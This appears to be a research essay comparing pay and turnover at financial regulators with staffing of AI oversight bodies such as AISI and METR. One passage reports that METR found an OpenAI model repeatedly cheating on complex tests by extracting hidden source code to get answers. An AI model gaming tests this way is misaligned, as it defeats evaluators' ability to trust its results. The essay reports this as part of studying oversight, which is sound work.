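Pay at the SEC has barely changed. The salary range in a grade 14 posting from March 2026, SEC's *Senior Counsel (Legal Review)* (2026), still matched the 2025 pay scale. The range in the enforcement posting two weeks later was 1% higher at both ends, so the agency seems to have given the same 1% raise that General Schedule employees got in January.

Staffing changed far more. In early 2025 the SEC offered employees $50,000 to leave, and in May its chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress that the staff had fallen from about 5,000 to about 4,200. The Federal Reserve Board, which doesn't depend on appropriations, announced in October 2025 that it would cut its bank supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

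The CFPB also lost much of its protected funding. Dodd-Frank had let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a fixed limit, so that it wouldn't have to ask Congress each year. In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, which led to a long court fight. In July Congress cut the funding limit by almost half.

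## Did higher pay make financial regulators better at their work?

Staff turnover at the SEC halved after Congress let the agency pay more, and higher pay was probably one of the reasons. It is much harder to tell whether the SEC also became better at catching fraud. The best-known research on regulators' performance examines where they work next rather than what they earn. Agencies with special powers to set pay still failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

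### Turnover at the SEC

More than 1,000 people, about a third of the staff, left the SEC between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001). Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners reached 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate in comparable government jobs. In 2001 the agency had 280 vacancies.

GAO asked current and former staff why they had left or wanted to leave. Pay was the most common reason, and 78% of former staff and 70% of current staff called it somewhat or very important. It mattered to more of the current attorneys (79%) than accountants (56%). Many also complained about unpaid overtime and poor administrative support, and 57% of former staff mentioned limited opportunities for promotion. The complaint about promotion was partly about pay, because attorneys who reached grade 14 had few higher-paid posts to move into.

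The SEC's higher pay scale followed in 2002. Turnover had fallen to 7.5% by 2005, according to a later update to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002). If sustained, that rate would mean the average employee stayed about 13 years, compared with less than seven at the earlier rate.

| Fiscal year | SEC turnover | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15% | Ordinary federal pay, at the end of the dot-com boom |
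| 2005 | 7.5% | Higher pay, a larger budget and faster hiring |
| 2020 | 3.8% | Higher pay, first year of the pandemic |
| 2022 | 6.4% | Higher pay, many Americans changing jobs |

Higher pay doesn't explain all of the fall in turnover. GAO also pointed to a large increase in funding and staff in 2003, new powers to hire accountants and examiners quickly, and more flexible working. The dot-com crash also ended much of the competition from law firms and startups, which were recruiting young professionals hard in 2000. The last two rows of the table, from The Block's *Government report* (2022), show how much turnover can change without pay reform. In 2022 it was much higher among senior officers, 20.8% of whom left.

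A second survey, GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), found staff significantly happier with their pay and working hours than in 2001. They were less happy with their immediate supervisors, how managers communicated, and the system for judging their performance. GAO left out anyone hired in the previous three years to keep the two surveys comparable, so the results miss the people the new salaries attracted. Some of the unhappiest staff from 2001 had also probably left by then. Still, the results are what one would expect if the SEC had fixed its pay but not its management.

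The improvement was also expensive. The SEC put the cost of its new pay scale at $76 million for 2003. With about 3,200 staff, a fall in turnover from 15% to 7.5% prevents roughly 240 departures a year. Even if higher pay explained the whole fall, each departure prevented cost a little over $300,000. This figure is crude because it ignores that higher pay also makes it easier to recruit good people.

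A better test would compare SEC attorneys with government attorneys who stayed on the General Schedule, such as those at the Justice Department. If turnover had halved there too, pay would not be the explanation. GAO's update doesn't make this comparison, so it can't show that higher pay caused the drop. It also doesn't measure the quality of the attorneys' work, which can't be inferred from low turnover because staff may stay whether they are excellent or unable to find other jobs.

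### Two accounts of the revolving door

A regulator's behaviour may depend on the salary she expects in her next job as well as on her current one. Many officials leave for the companies they used to regulate, or for law firms that defend those companies. There are two opposing theories about how the prospect of such a job affects their work.

One theory is that regulators go easy on firms that might later hire them. Economists call this rent-seeking, or a quid pro quo. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS.

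The other theory, known as the human capital or "schooling" theory, is that employers want skill, so an ambitious official works harder to acquire it and show it off by learning the rules thoroughly and winning difficult cases. But under this theory, officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules also have a reason to make the rules complicated.

The theories predict different effects from raising pay. If officials are lenient because they want a better-paid job, higher salaries should make them stricter, since they would have less to gain by leaving. If the prospect of that job makes them work harder, a raise might slightly weaken their motivation but keep experienced people longer.

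### Bank regulators' careers

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for an American bank regulator. It tracks each person's job year by year from 1988 to 2013 and compares moves in and out of regulation with the state of the economy and the strictness of enforcement.

More regulators left for the private sector during booms than around recessions. But moves between regulation and private employment were less than half as common as job changes within the private sector.

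To test the two theories, Lucca and colleagues counted the harshest enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, in each state and year. More officials left during strict periods, which fits the schooling theory better. If officials earned their next job through leniency, fewer should have left during those periods.

This is fairly weak evidence, and the economists call it somewhat naive. They could see how strict an agency was, but not how strict the people who left it had been. A bank under investigation needs staff who understand the rules, but it might hire the most lenient examiner from a strict office.

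Their findings on retention are more worrying. Among people who became regulators in 1988, about 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. People with more education left sooner. The data may overstate the fall, because someone who spent one year at the FDIC in 1988 could easily have dropped it from a CV by 2013. But the fall is hard to dismiss entirely, and it happened while the main federal bank regulators had special pay powers, though finance wages had risen much faster than regulators' wages.

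Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a warning from economists that limiting moves to industry could make it even harder for regulators to attract and keep talented people.

### SEC lawyers in court

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, could link individual officials to their decisions. They studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms.

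They used three measures of tough enforcement: the damages the SEC collected, whether the case led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. The last is a good test of leniency because charging an executive makes an influential enemy.

In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger amounts, but their cases did not differ in how often they involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The clearest results were for lawyers who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. In their 2014 manuscript, deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers whose future employer was at the 75th percentile of this specialisation with those whose future employer was at the median. The lawyers who joined the more specialised firms had collected 28% more in damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to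 involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

So the firms with the most to gain from a friendly SEC lawyer seem to have hired the tough ones. Perhaps these were simply the best lawyers, who would have won more anyway. The study controlled for education and experience, but these are poor measures of talent. Whether talent explains their record matters less for the public than for the theory, since good lawyers did tough work at the SEC before they left.

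However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the defence firm employed many former SEC staff. Personal connections could be most useful in both situations.

The larger problem is that the study starts only once the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could drop an investigation before then, and nobody outside would know. The New York Times quoted Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, as saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached that stage. Hayes (2015) went further in a published response, *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, and argued that the study's limitations were too great for any meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh for the cases the study covers,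 but it is a fair warning against applying the result to the SEC as a whole.

### What employers get

Another way to choose between the theories is to see what happens at firms that hire former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines such hires among executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015.

On the day firms announced these appointments, their share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry. The firms' later behaviour suggests that investors valued the new executives' expertise rather than expecting favours from the regulator. In the following quarter, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms borrowed less, and some cut their dividends. The effects were mostly stronger when the new executive came from an agency that monitors banks' risks, and they did not appear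 when the agency had never regulated the firm.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* also reports little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before or after an appointment. The data cover only public enforcement, so secret favours could still exist. The former regulator also may not have caused the fall in risk. A bank that has already decided to become more cautious, perhaps because its regulator insisted, might hire an ex-regulator to help.

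### Officials who avoid a raise

The strongest evidence for leniency comes from a salary threshold in American ethics law. Senior federal employees may not contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer for one year after they leave. The rule applies to anyone whose base salary is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. Someone paid just below the threshold can contact former colleagues for a new employer much sooner.

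Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for employees who deliberately kept their pay below the threshold. In payroll records from 2004 to 2021, they found unusually many employees just under it at 33 agencies, including the SEC, the FDIC and the CFTC. They estimated that 49% of staff at these agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 in salary to stay below the threshold. The employees who stayed below it had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues until they came near the threshold, when their progress slowed.

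The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a version of the paper from three months earlier, Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the share at 31% and the sacrifice at $11,000. But the evidence for the behaviour itself is fairly convincing, because the SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff started to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

Under that change, only SEC lawyers above the threshold faced the one-year restriction from 2014. The lawyers above the threshold then increased their enforcement activity relative to those below it. They seem to have become stricter once their prospects outside the SEC were less attractive, as the leniency theory predicts.

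The paper's other comparison is less persuasive. Agencies with many employees below the threshold issue fewer and less burdensome rules than other agencies. But financial regulators differ from the rest of government in many ways, any of which could affect how many rules they write.

The SEC result and the study of SEC lawyers in court could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. A lawyer who hopes to join a defence firm might start fewer cases but fight harder in the ones she brings, because losing in court would embarrass her and outsiders wouldn't see the cases she dropped. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises more recent work on company directors and officers, which concludes that restrictions should vary with the agency an official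 comes from and the job she takes.

Stricter rules would probably make regulators slightly less lenient and slightly harder to recruit. In a simulation based on their data, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that a two-year restriction would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. They estimated that abolishing the restriction would raise recruitment by 0.2% and leniency by 1.7%. The effects are small partly because people can avoid the rule by refusing a raise.

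The threshold also matters for AI because it almost exactly matches the pay ceiling for researchers at CAISSI. Level II is $228,000 in 2026, so the rule now starts at a base salary of about $197,200. Anyone the government used critical pay to raise above that ceiling would normally face the restriction too, so some candidates might not want the raise.

### Why the ablest regulators leave in a boom

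Regulators could be weak even without pay caps. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) built an economic model in which regulators are less able than bankers even though no law limits their pay.

In the model, able workers succeed at a task two times in three and less able workers one time in three, whether they work for a bank or a regulator. A bank earns $300,000 from each success (in the paper's example, with dollars added), and competition forces it to pay workers what they bring in. Able bankers earn $200,000 on average and less able ones $100,000. Both kinds of worker enjoy working for a regulator, perhaps because it serves the public, and value that enjoyment at $50,000 a year.

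The regulator can therefore hire an able worker for $150,000 or a less able one for $50,000. The able worker costs three times as much but can be expected to complete only twice as many successful investigations. With $15 million, the regulator could hire 100 able investigators and expect about 67 successful investigations, or 300 less able ones and expect 100. A sensible agency hires the less able workers first, and hires able ones only when there are no more less able workers to hire.

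A banking boom makes each success at a bank worth more. Salaries at banks rise, so the regulator has to offer more to everyone, but its budget stays the same. It can no longer afford as many people, and the able ones leave first. Fewer regulators, who are less able on average, then watch more bankers. Misconduct rises, and banking becomes even more attractive because people who misbehave are less likely to get caught.

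The agency therefore most needs a bigger budget during a boom, when the industry looks healthy and legislators see the least reason to fund oversight. A levy that rises with the industry's revenue would help by increasing the agency's budget during booms.

The model also gives a reason to be careful with cooling-off rules. In an extended version, young people join the regulator partly to learn, and those who become highly skilled move to banks mid-career. If the government blocked those moves, young recruits would want higher salaries from the start.

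The evidence supports part of the model. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators leave during booms and that better-educated regulators leave sooner. The model also predicts that the most able regulators respond most strongly to booms, but they found no significant difference between the responses of more and less educated regulators. Education is only a rough measure of ability, so this doesn't refute the model, but its central prediction hasn't been established.

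The model also assumes that several weaker investigators can replace one strong one. That may be reasonable for routine bank examinations, but it is much less so for testing inside an AI lab, which admits only a few outsiders.

### The 2008 crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. Regulators often kept rating institutions as sound until shortly before the institutions collapsed.

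Washington Mutual is the clearest example. According to a Senate investigation, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. Yet the office never took public enforcement action over the bank's lending practices. The examiners already received special pay. Raising it further would not have changed their superiors' reliance on the bank's promises to fix the problems, or the office's reliance on the bank for a large share of its income.

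The SEC had a different problem with Bear Stearns, an investment bank that nearly failed in March 2008. The SEC's inspector general found that staff knew about the bank's heavy borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities but did not make it reduce either. The SEC supervised the largest investment banks under a programme they had joined voluntarily. When its chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September, he said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

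Ability probably mattered more in the case of Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm was a fraud worth tens of billions of dollars on paper. The SEC received detailed complaints about him over 16 years and examined or investigated him several times without discovering the fraud. Its inspector general blamed inexperienced staff, among other failings. A lawyer who had joined the agency less than two years earlier did much of the work on the 2006 investigation. Investigators could have exposed Madoff by checking with outside parties whether his trades had taken place.

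A higher salary might have kept someone at the SEC who knew to do that. But this investigation took place four years after the pay reform, when turnover had already halved. Either the raise was too small to keep enough experienced people, or managers gave the case to the wrong people.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

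The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, published a critical review of its own work seven weeks after the bank's collapse. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower the bank's rating for this risk when it collapsed.

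Some of this was a failure of judgement. The review found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. More experienced examiners might have recognised this, and higher pay could have helped the Federal Reserve recruit or keep them, although it could already set its own salaries.

Much of the delay had other causes, which higher pay for examiners would not have changed. Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had put them under pressure to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion and to place less of a burden on banks. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size. And the Federal Reserve had too few supervisors. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervision staff shrank by 3% while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

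Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later, offers more support for paying people well. The FDIC found in its review of that case that it had been unable to adequately staff a dedicated examination team from 2017 to 2023, and had finished some reviews late or not at all. Higher pay can often fill vacancies, but the FDIC was already paying well above the General Schedule, so it may need to offer a larger premium in New York.

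### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is that the AI pay gap is much larger. In 2001 SEC officials told GAO that their staff often earned 50% less than people in comparable private jobs, so a 10% raise would have closed about a tenth of the gap. A CAISI researcher on $197,200 earns about 80% less than the $1 million typical at a frontier lab, and a 10% raise would close only about 2.5% of that gap.

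The same raise would close more than a fifth of the gap with METR's minimum salary of about $286,000. Competing with METR is also closer to the SEC's aim, which was to keep up with other regulators. The evidence from finance gives some reason to think that a moderate raise would help CAISSI compete with employers like METR, but almost no reason to think it would help CAISSI compete with OpenAI.

Paying lab employees in stock makes the effect of a boom larger, because their pay rises automatically with the share price. If Bond and Glode are right that the most capable regulators leave when industry pay rises, agencies that oversee AI should expect to lose people faster than bank regulators do, and to regain some of them if share prices crash.

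Lab stock also makes people who arrive from industry a greater concern. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. That is mildly reassuring about former lab employees, but a researcher who keeps her shares has millions of dollars invested in her old lab, while lawyers don't normally have such a stake in the companies their old firm defended.

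Officials also have less reason to be lenient when many employers could hire them. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks and many law firms that deal with the SEC, so an official who angers one can work for another. This may have helped the tough SEC lawyers, since any of several specialist firms could reward them for their skill. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator who embarrasses one loses a large part of the market for her skills. That gives her more reason to be lenient than a bank examiner has.

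On the other hand, labs want people who can find weaknesses in their models and security. An evaluator who breaks a lab's monitoring system has shown a skill the lab would pay for, much as a lawyer does by winning a case. Finding flaws probably helps an evaluator's job prospects most when the flaws are technical and the lab wants to fix them. It is less likely to protect the prospects of someone who concludes that the lab should not release a profitable model at all.

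Legal powers may be the most important difference. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, and the SEC can sue. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, much as the SEC did with Bear Stearns. If CAISI hired ten outstanding researchers, they could find more dangers in a model but could not make the company fix the problems. The EU AI Office does have legal powers over the labs, but its salaries are low. Higher pay there would go to people who could require a lab to act on their findings, if their superiors let them.

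## Is pay the main thing that keeps researchers in the labs?

Pay probably keeps some researchers in the labs, but there are other plausible reasons to stay. Labs have far more computing power than other employers and the closest access to unreleased models, and many safety researchers believe they do more good inside a lab than they could elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many researchers would leave if pay were equal.

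### What people say when they leave

Researchers who quit a lab over safety rarely mention money. Benton left Anthropic in late August for a job at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that the public could remain unaware even if a company lost control of its systems. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

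Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. He told her that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch* notes that several other researchers have hinted at disagreements over how quickly companies should release new models.

These statements are weak evidence about everyone else because they come from people who left the labs despite the pay. A researcher who stays for a $2 million stock grant has little reason to say so publicly, and people who move from AISI or a nonprofit to a lab seldom give their reasons publicly either. People may answer more frankly in confidential surveys, like the one in which most former SEC staff told the GAO that pay had mattered. A similar survey of people who have left AISI and METR would be cheap and useful.

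Many people who stay are worried too. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than humans can control it, according to 金融界. If 1% of them had moved to METR, its staff of 35 would have grown by more than a third. Many of the signatories may not have the skills METR needs, so pay can't fully explain why people sign a letter but don't change jobs.

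Another explanation, from Benton, is that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because they think less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. They may sincerely believe this, but the belief is also convenient for someone with millions of dollars in unvested stock. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, lists mostly altruistic reasons for taking such a job. One reader replied that the main reason was money and status, and that people should be clear-eyed about it.

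### METR can't find enough people

METR's head, Beth Barnes, told *Business Insider* in August 2026 that METR could already raise the money it needed but was limited by a shortage of talent. According to 金融界, she would like the team to be many times larger. The shortage persisted despite salaries of up to $503,000, and METR researcher Neev Parikh said it already restricted how many questions METR could study.

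That is weaker evidence against pay as the explanation than it sounds, because a shortage always depends on the price. A tenant who will pay no more than $500 a month will find a severe shortage of flats in San Francisco. Half a million dollars is a very high salary by most standards, but it is about half of what Epoch AI thinks most frontier lab researchers earn in total. In the same article, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that METR's pay was close to the companies' but came without stock.

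Economists debated this question in the 1950s, when American employers complained that they couldn't find enough engineers and scientists. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959) that vacancies can last for years if demand keeps growing and employers are slow to raise salaries to the level that would fill them. This can happen even if no worker is irreplaceable. It could easily be happening to METR, which has raised its pay quickly while demand for people who can evaluate AI has also grown quickly.

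An employer may also have a good reason not to offer more. If METR paid all 35 of its staff $503,000 and could attract five more researchers for $1 million each, the new salaries would cost $5 million a year. But the existing staff would probably want the same, and paying all 40 people $1 million would raise the annual total from $17.6 million to $40 million, an increase of about $4.5 million for each new researcher. Barnes could therefore have plenty of money to hire at METR's current salaries and still be right not to pay what it would take to attract more researchers.

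There may also be a shortage of skilled people, even though safety jobs attract many applicants. Kidd says that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations jobs, and that jobs requiring specialist safety skills are more selective. Lab safety teams also have many more candidates than places, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*. If METR rejects most applicants because they can't do the work, a higher salary will help only if it attracts different people. Many of those people already work on safety at a lab, so the lab's loss would partly offset METR's gain.

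AISI has had similar trouble with senior staff. After becoming its chief scientist in 2024, Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that every part of AI safety was understaffed, and that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers.

Yet AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about three times METR's total headcount, although its highest normal salary is well below METR's lowest offer for technical researchers. Pay alone can't explain that difference in size. AISI has a larger budget, and it may hire more junior people and have a lower hiring bar. London salaries are also lower than those in Berkeley. Still, the comparison suggests that a public institute can recruit many researchers without paying close to lab salaries, even if it struggles to get the most experienced ones.

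### How much pay will scientists give up?

Scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer. The best-known evidence comes from Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which surveyed biologists with PhDs about their job offers. Only some of the employers would let them publish their research.

Stern compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists may get both more freedom and more money, which could make comparisons between different scientists misleading. Jobs that allowed publication paid roughly 20% to 25% less. The sample was small, and some of the biologists may have valued publishing because it could lead to a better-paid job later. Even so, the study shows that a fairly large pay gap can exist without everyone taking the higher offer.

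If the same discount applied to someone earning $1 million at a lab, she would accept $750,000 to $800,000 for a job with more freedom. METR's $503,000 would be a pay cut of about 50%, and AISI's £145,000 a cut of about 80%. On this evidence, a preference for independent work could make up for part of the gap but not most of it. But this extrapolates a long way from ordinary salaries. A biologist who gives up a quarter of an ordinary salary may have trouble paying her mortgage, while someone who has earned $1 million a year for several years can afford to give up much more.

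Scientists also differ in what they want from a job. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed more than 400 American PhD students in science and engineering for *A Taste for Science?* (2010). Those who preferred a career in industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and less about publishing and choosing their own research, than those who preferred academia. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), a later survey of about 1,900 students, most preferred a job that allowed publishing, but the extra salary they wanted for giving it up varied widely.

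Roach and Sauermann's results suggest that many of the researchers who care most about independence never joined a lab or have already left. The labs' current staff may therefore be harder to attract with independence than Stern's biologists were. The students who leaned towards industry also wanted resources, which the labs offer in addition to higher pay.

### Computing power and unreleased models

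OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, probably mostly for computing. That is $29 million a day. At that rate, AISI's annual funding of £66 million would last three days, and the $10 million that its American counterpart receives would last about eight hours.

The gap per person is also large. OpenAI's payment works out at about $220,000 a month for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, compared with the $15,000 a month that Anthropic gives its trainee fellows for computing. A few large training runs may account for much of OpenAI's total, so an ordinary safety researcher there controls far less than that. AISI can also use public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and serves researchers in many fields. That year, xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis.

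How much a researcher needs a lab's infrastructure depends on the research. Someone who wants to retrain a frontier model to test a new safety method can do it only at a lab. Many other experiments need much less. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* wrote that lab infrastructure allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more of a nuisance.

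Geoffrey Irving now works mainly on research that needs less computing power. By August 2026 he had left AISI and co-founded Resolution, which studies how to align AI systems much more capable than people. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Resolution would use mathematical models and small experiments designed to reveal problems that might appear only in stronger systems. He thinks the labs should have large theory teams, and says they claim to want them but haven't built them. Pay and computing power won't keep a researcher in a lab if she wants to work on a large theory team and the lab doesn't have one.

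Access to models is harder to replace. METR sees some models before their public release. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model repeatedly cheated in complex tests, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the right answer. According to 金融界, METR gave OpenAI its report before the release. But a lab decides what an outside tester may see and for how long, while its own staff can study a model throughout training and try to change it.

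Colleagues are another attraction. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* argues that a lab may offer stronger collaborators, more information, better models and more computing power. These advantages partly depend on pay, since labs can afford to hire many of the people other researchers want to work with. If METR and AISI could pay enough to recruit 20 senior researchers from the labs, the next 20 might be easier to persuade.

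### Visas, hiring and working conditions

Some researchers can't take an oversight job at any salary. Citizenship rules keep most foreign researchers out of AISI's American counterpart, and some of AISI's own work requires security clearance. The usual British clearance for regular access to secret material normally requires five years' residence in the UK, which excludes many people who would have to move to London for the job.

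Government agencies can also lose candidates by hiring slowly. The average federal hire has taken about 100 days in recent years, and a researcher with an offer from a lab may have to answer within a few weeks. A higher government salary doesn't help if the agency makes its offer after that deadline.

Working conditions at AISI seem mixed. In 2024, Irving described talented colleagues, good conversations and acceptable food, and said it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several AISI staff had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had seen a counsellor, according to 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. Four people familiar with the situation blamed the intense testing before each release and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading.

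Better pay might help AISI hire more testers, which would ease the workload. It would do little to ease the fear of what the models might become, and moving to a lab might not help with that either. Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building.

### Do researchers do more good inside a lab or outside?

For researchers who care mainly about safety, the chance that their work gets used could matter more than pay or computing power. The argument for joining a lab is that safety research reduces risk only if it changes how someone builds or uses a powerful model. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* points out that an outsider has to hope the right people at a lab will read her work, believe it and act on it, while an employee's managers are supposed to persuade those people for her.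 This advantage grows if powerful AI is only a few years away, because outside ideas have less time to spread.

Irving reached the opposite conclusion when he left Google DeepMind for AISI. He thought that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate to be more careful. Most people at the labs meant well, he wrote, but market forces kept pushing them to put speed first. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* quotes him as saying that this pressure was hard to resist even for labs that wanted to prioritise safety. He was also uneasy that safety work in a lab can speed up AI progress. Few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so he expected to have much more impact there. All but one of the people he consulted agreed, although he may have consulted people who already shared his views.

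Much of the disagreement is about who would do the job otherwise. Suppose a researcher would produce ten useful results a year at a lab but only six at METR. Without her, the lab would hire a runner-up who would produce nine, while METR's vacancy would stay open. She would therefore add one result a year at the lab and six at METR. If the runner-up would produce only three, the researcher would add seven at the lab, making it the better choice.

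Lab safety teams get many applicants, which suggests that the next-best candidate for a job is often good. This supports Irving's view for most researchers. The argument is weaker for the very best, who may be hard to replace. Their enormous pay doesn't prove that they are, because the superstar effect can turn a small advantage in ability into a large difference in pay.

People also disagree about how much influence researchers have inside a lab. Staff can have real power. In 2023, OpenAI employees helped bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board removed him. Yet in 2024 many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders to give safety enough priority. A single new researcher will probably have more influence on her team than on the company.

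Outside organisations can also change what labs do. Redwood Research pioneered the control methods that labs such as Google DeepMind now use in their safety work. This suggests that some important technical safety work can be done outside labs, although work that needs unreleased models often has to be done inside them.

If researchers stay because they think labs are the best place to reduce risk, higher pay elsewhere will not persuade many of them to leave. It could still matter to undecided people. Someone who thinks working at METR is only slightly better for the world than working at Anthropic might not give up $500,000 a year to do it, but might give up $100,000.

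### Telling a pay problem from a supply problem

Hiring records would be the simplest evidence. If METR made 20 offers in a year and ten candidates took lab jobs instead, pay or something else about the labs would be limiting its growth. If it interviewed 500 people, found only eight who were good enough and hired seven of them, the main problem would be a shortage of skilled candidates or too high a hiring bar. AISI and METR could publish such figures without naming anyone. The records would not include researchers who never apply because they assume the pay is too low, so both organizations would also need to survey people at the labs.

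An experiment would be better evidence, and Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi ran one with the Mexican government, described in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013). When hiring community development workers, the government randomly advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who were no less motivated by public service, and made candidates more likely to accept a job. Candidates were less willing to work far from home or in poorer, more violent areas, but higher pay partly offset this.

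METR or AISI could run a similar experiment by offering different salaries to two randomly chosen groups of lab researchers. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could detect a large effect but not a modest one. Some offers would also need to be near $1 million, because comparing $400,000 with $500,000 might show no effect even if a much higher salary would persuade researchers to leave.

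Anthropic's stock market listing provides a natural experiment. As restrictions on selling expire, its staff will be able to sell much of their vested stock. If more of them then move to nonprofits and government, while departures from Google DeepMind stay the same, money was probably part of what had kept them. Google DeepMind's staff are a reasonable comparison because Google's shares have traded publicly for years. If few people left Anthropic, the result would be hard to interpret, because many employees will still have unvested stock to lose.

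Painter told *Business Insider* that more lab employees might join METR if there were a clear system of AI regulation. This prediction could test the other explanations. If lawmakers required independent audits and METR could then hire many more people from the labs without raising its pay relative to theirs, that would probably mean researchers had been waiting for jobs with more influence.

Even if the main limit is the number of safety researchers, pay can help increase that number. Irving wants Resolution to recruit strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who have never worked on alignment, and he told 80,000 Hours that Resolution could pay them well. Even METR's minimum salary would be a raise for many professors, but a safety organisation would have to persuade them to leave secure jobs and find people to teach them the field.

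## Does independent AI oversight need lab-level expertise and pay?

Oversight bodies need some staff who understand frontier models about as well as lab researchers do, but they can recruit at least some of these people for much less than a lab would pay. In 2026, AISI and METR carried out difficult investigations of frontier models without offering lab-level pay. Their limits had more to do with what the labs would let them see and publish.

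The argument for lab-level pay is that proper oversight of AI companies takes people who understand frontier models, that such people are scarce, and that they will leave the labs only for similar pay. METR's and AISI's trouble with hiring shows that the scarcity is real. The claims about expertise and pay are more doubtful.

### Which oversight work needs frontier expertise?

People who have never trained an AI model can do much of the oversight work. A lawyer can check whether a company reported an incident on time, and a security engineer who used to work for a bank can check who is able to copy a model.

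Judging a lab's safety claims is harder. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the dangers of AI that automates AI research. The company gave METR a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

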